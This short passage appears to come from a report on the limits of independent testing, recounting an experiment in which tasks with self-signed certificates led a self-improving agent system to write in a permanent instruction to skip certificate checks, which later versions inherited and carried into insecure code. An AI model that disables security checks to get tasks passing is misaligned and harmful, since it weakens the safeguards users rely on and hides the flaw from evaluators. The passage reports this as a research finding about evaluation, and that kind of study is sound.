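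An independent test can find only the faults it covers. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system whose agents can rewrite their own improvement procedure. Roesner and Kohno added tasks to its benchmark that used self-signed security certificates. In response, the system added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further evolution on a clean benchmark.
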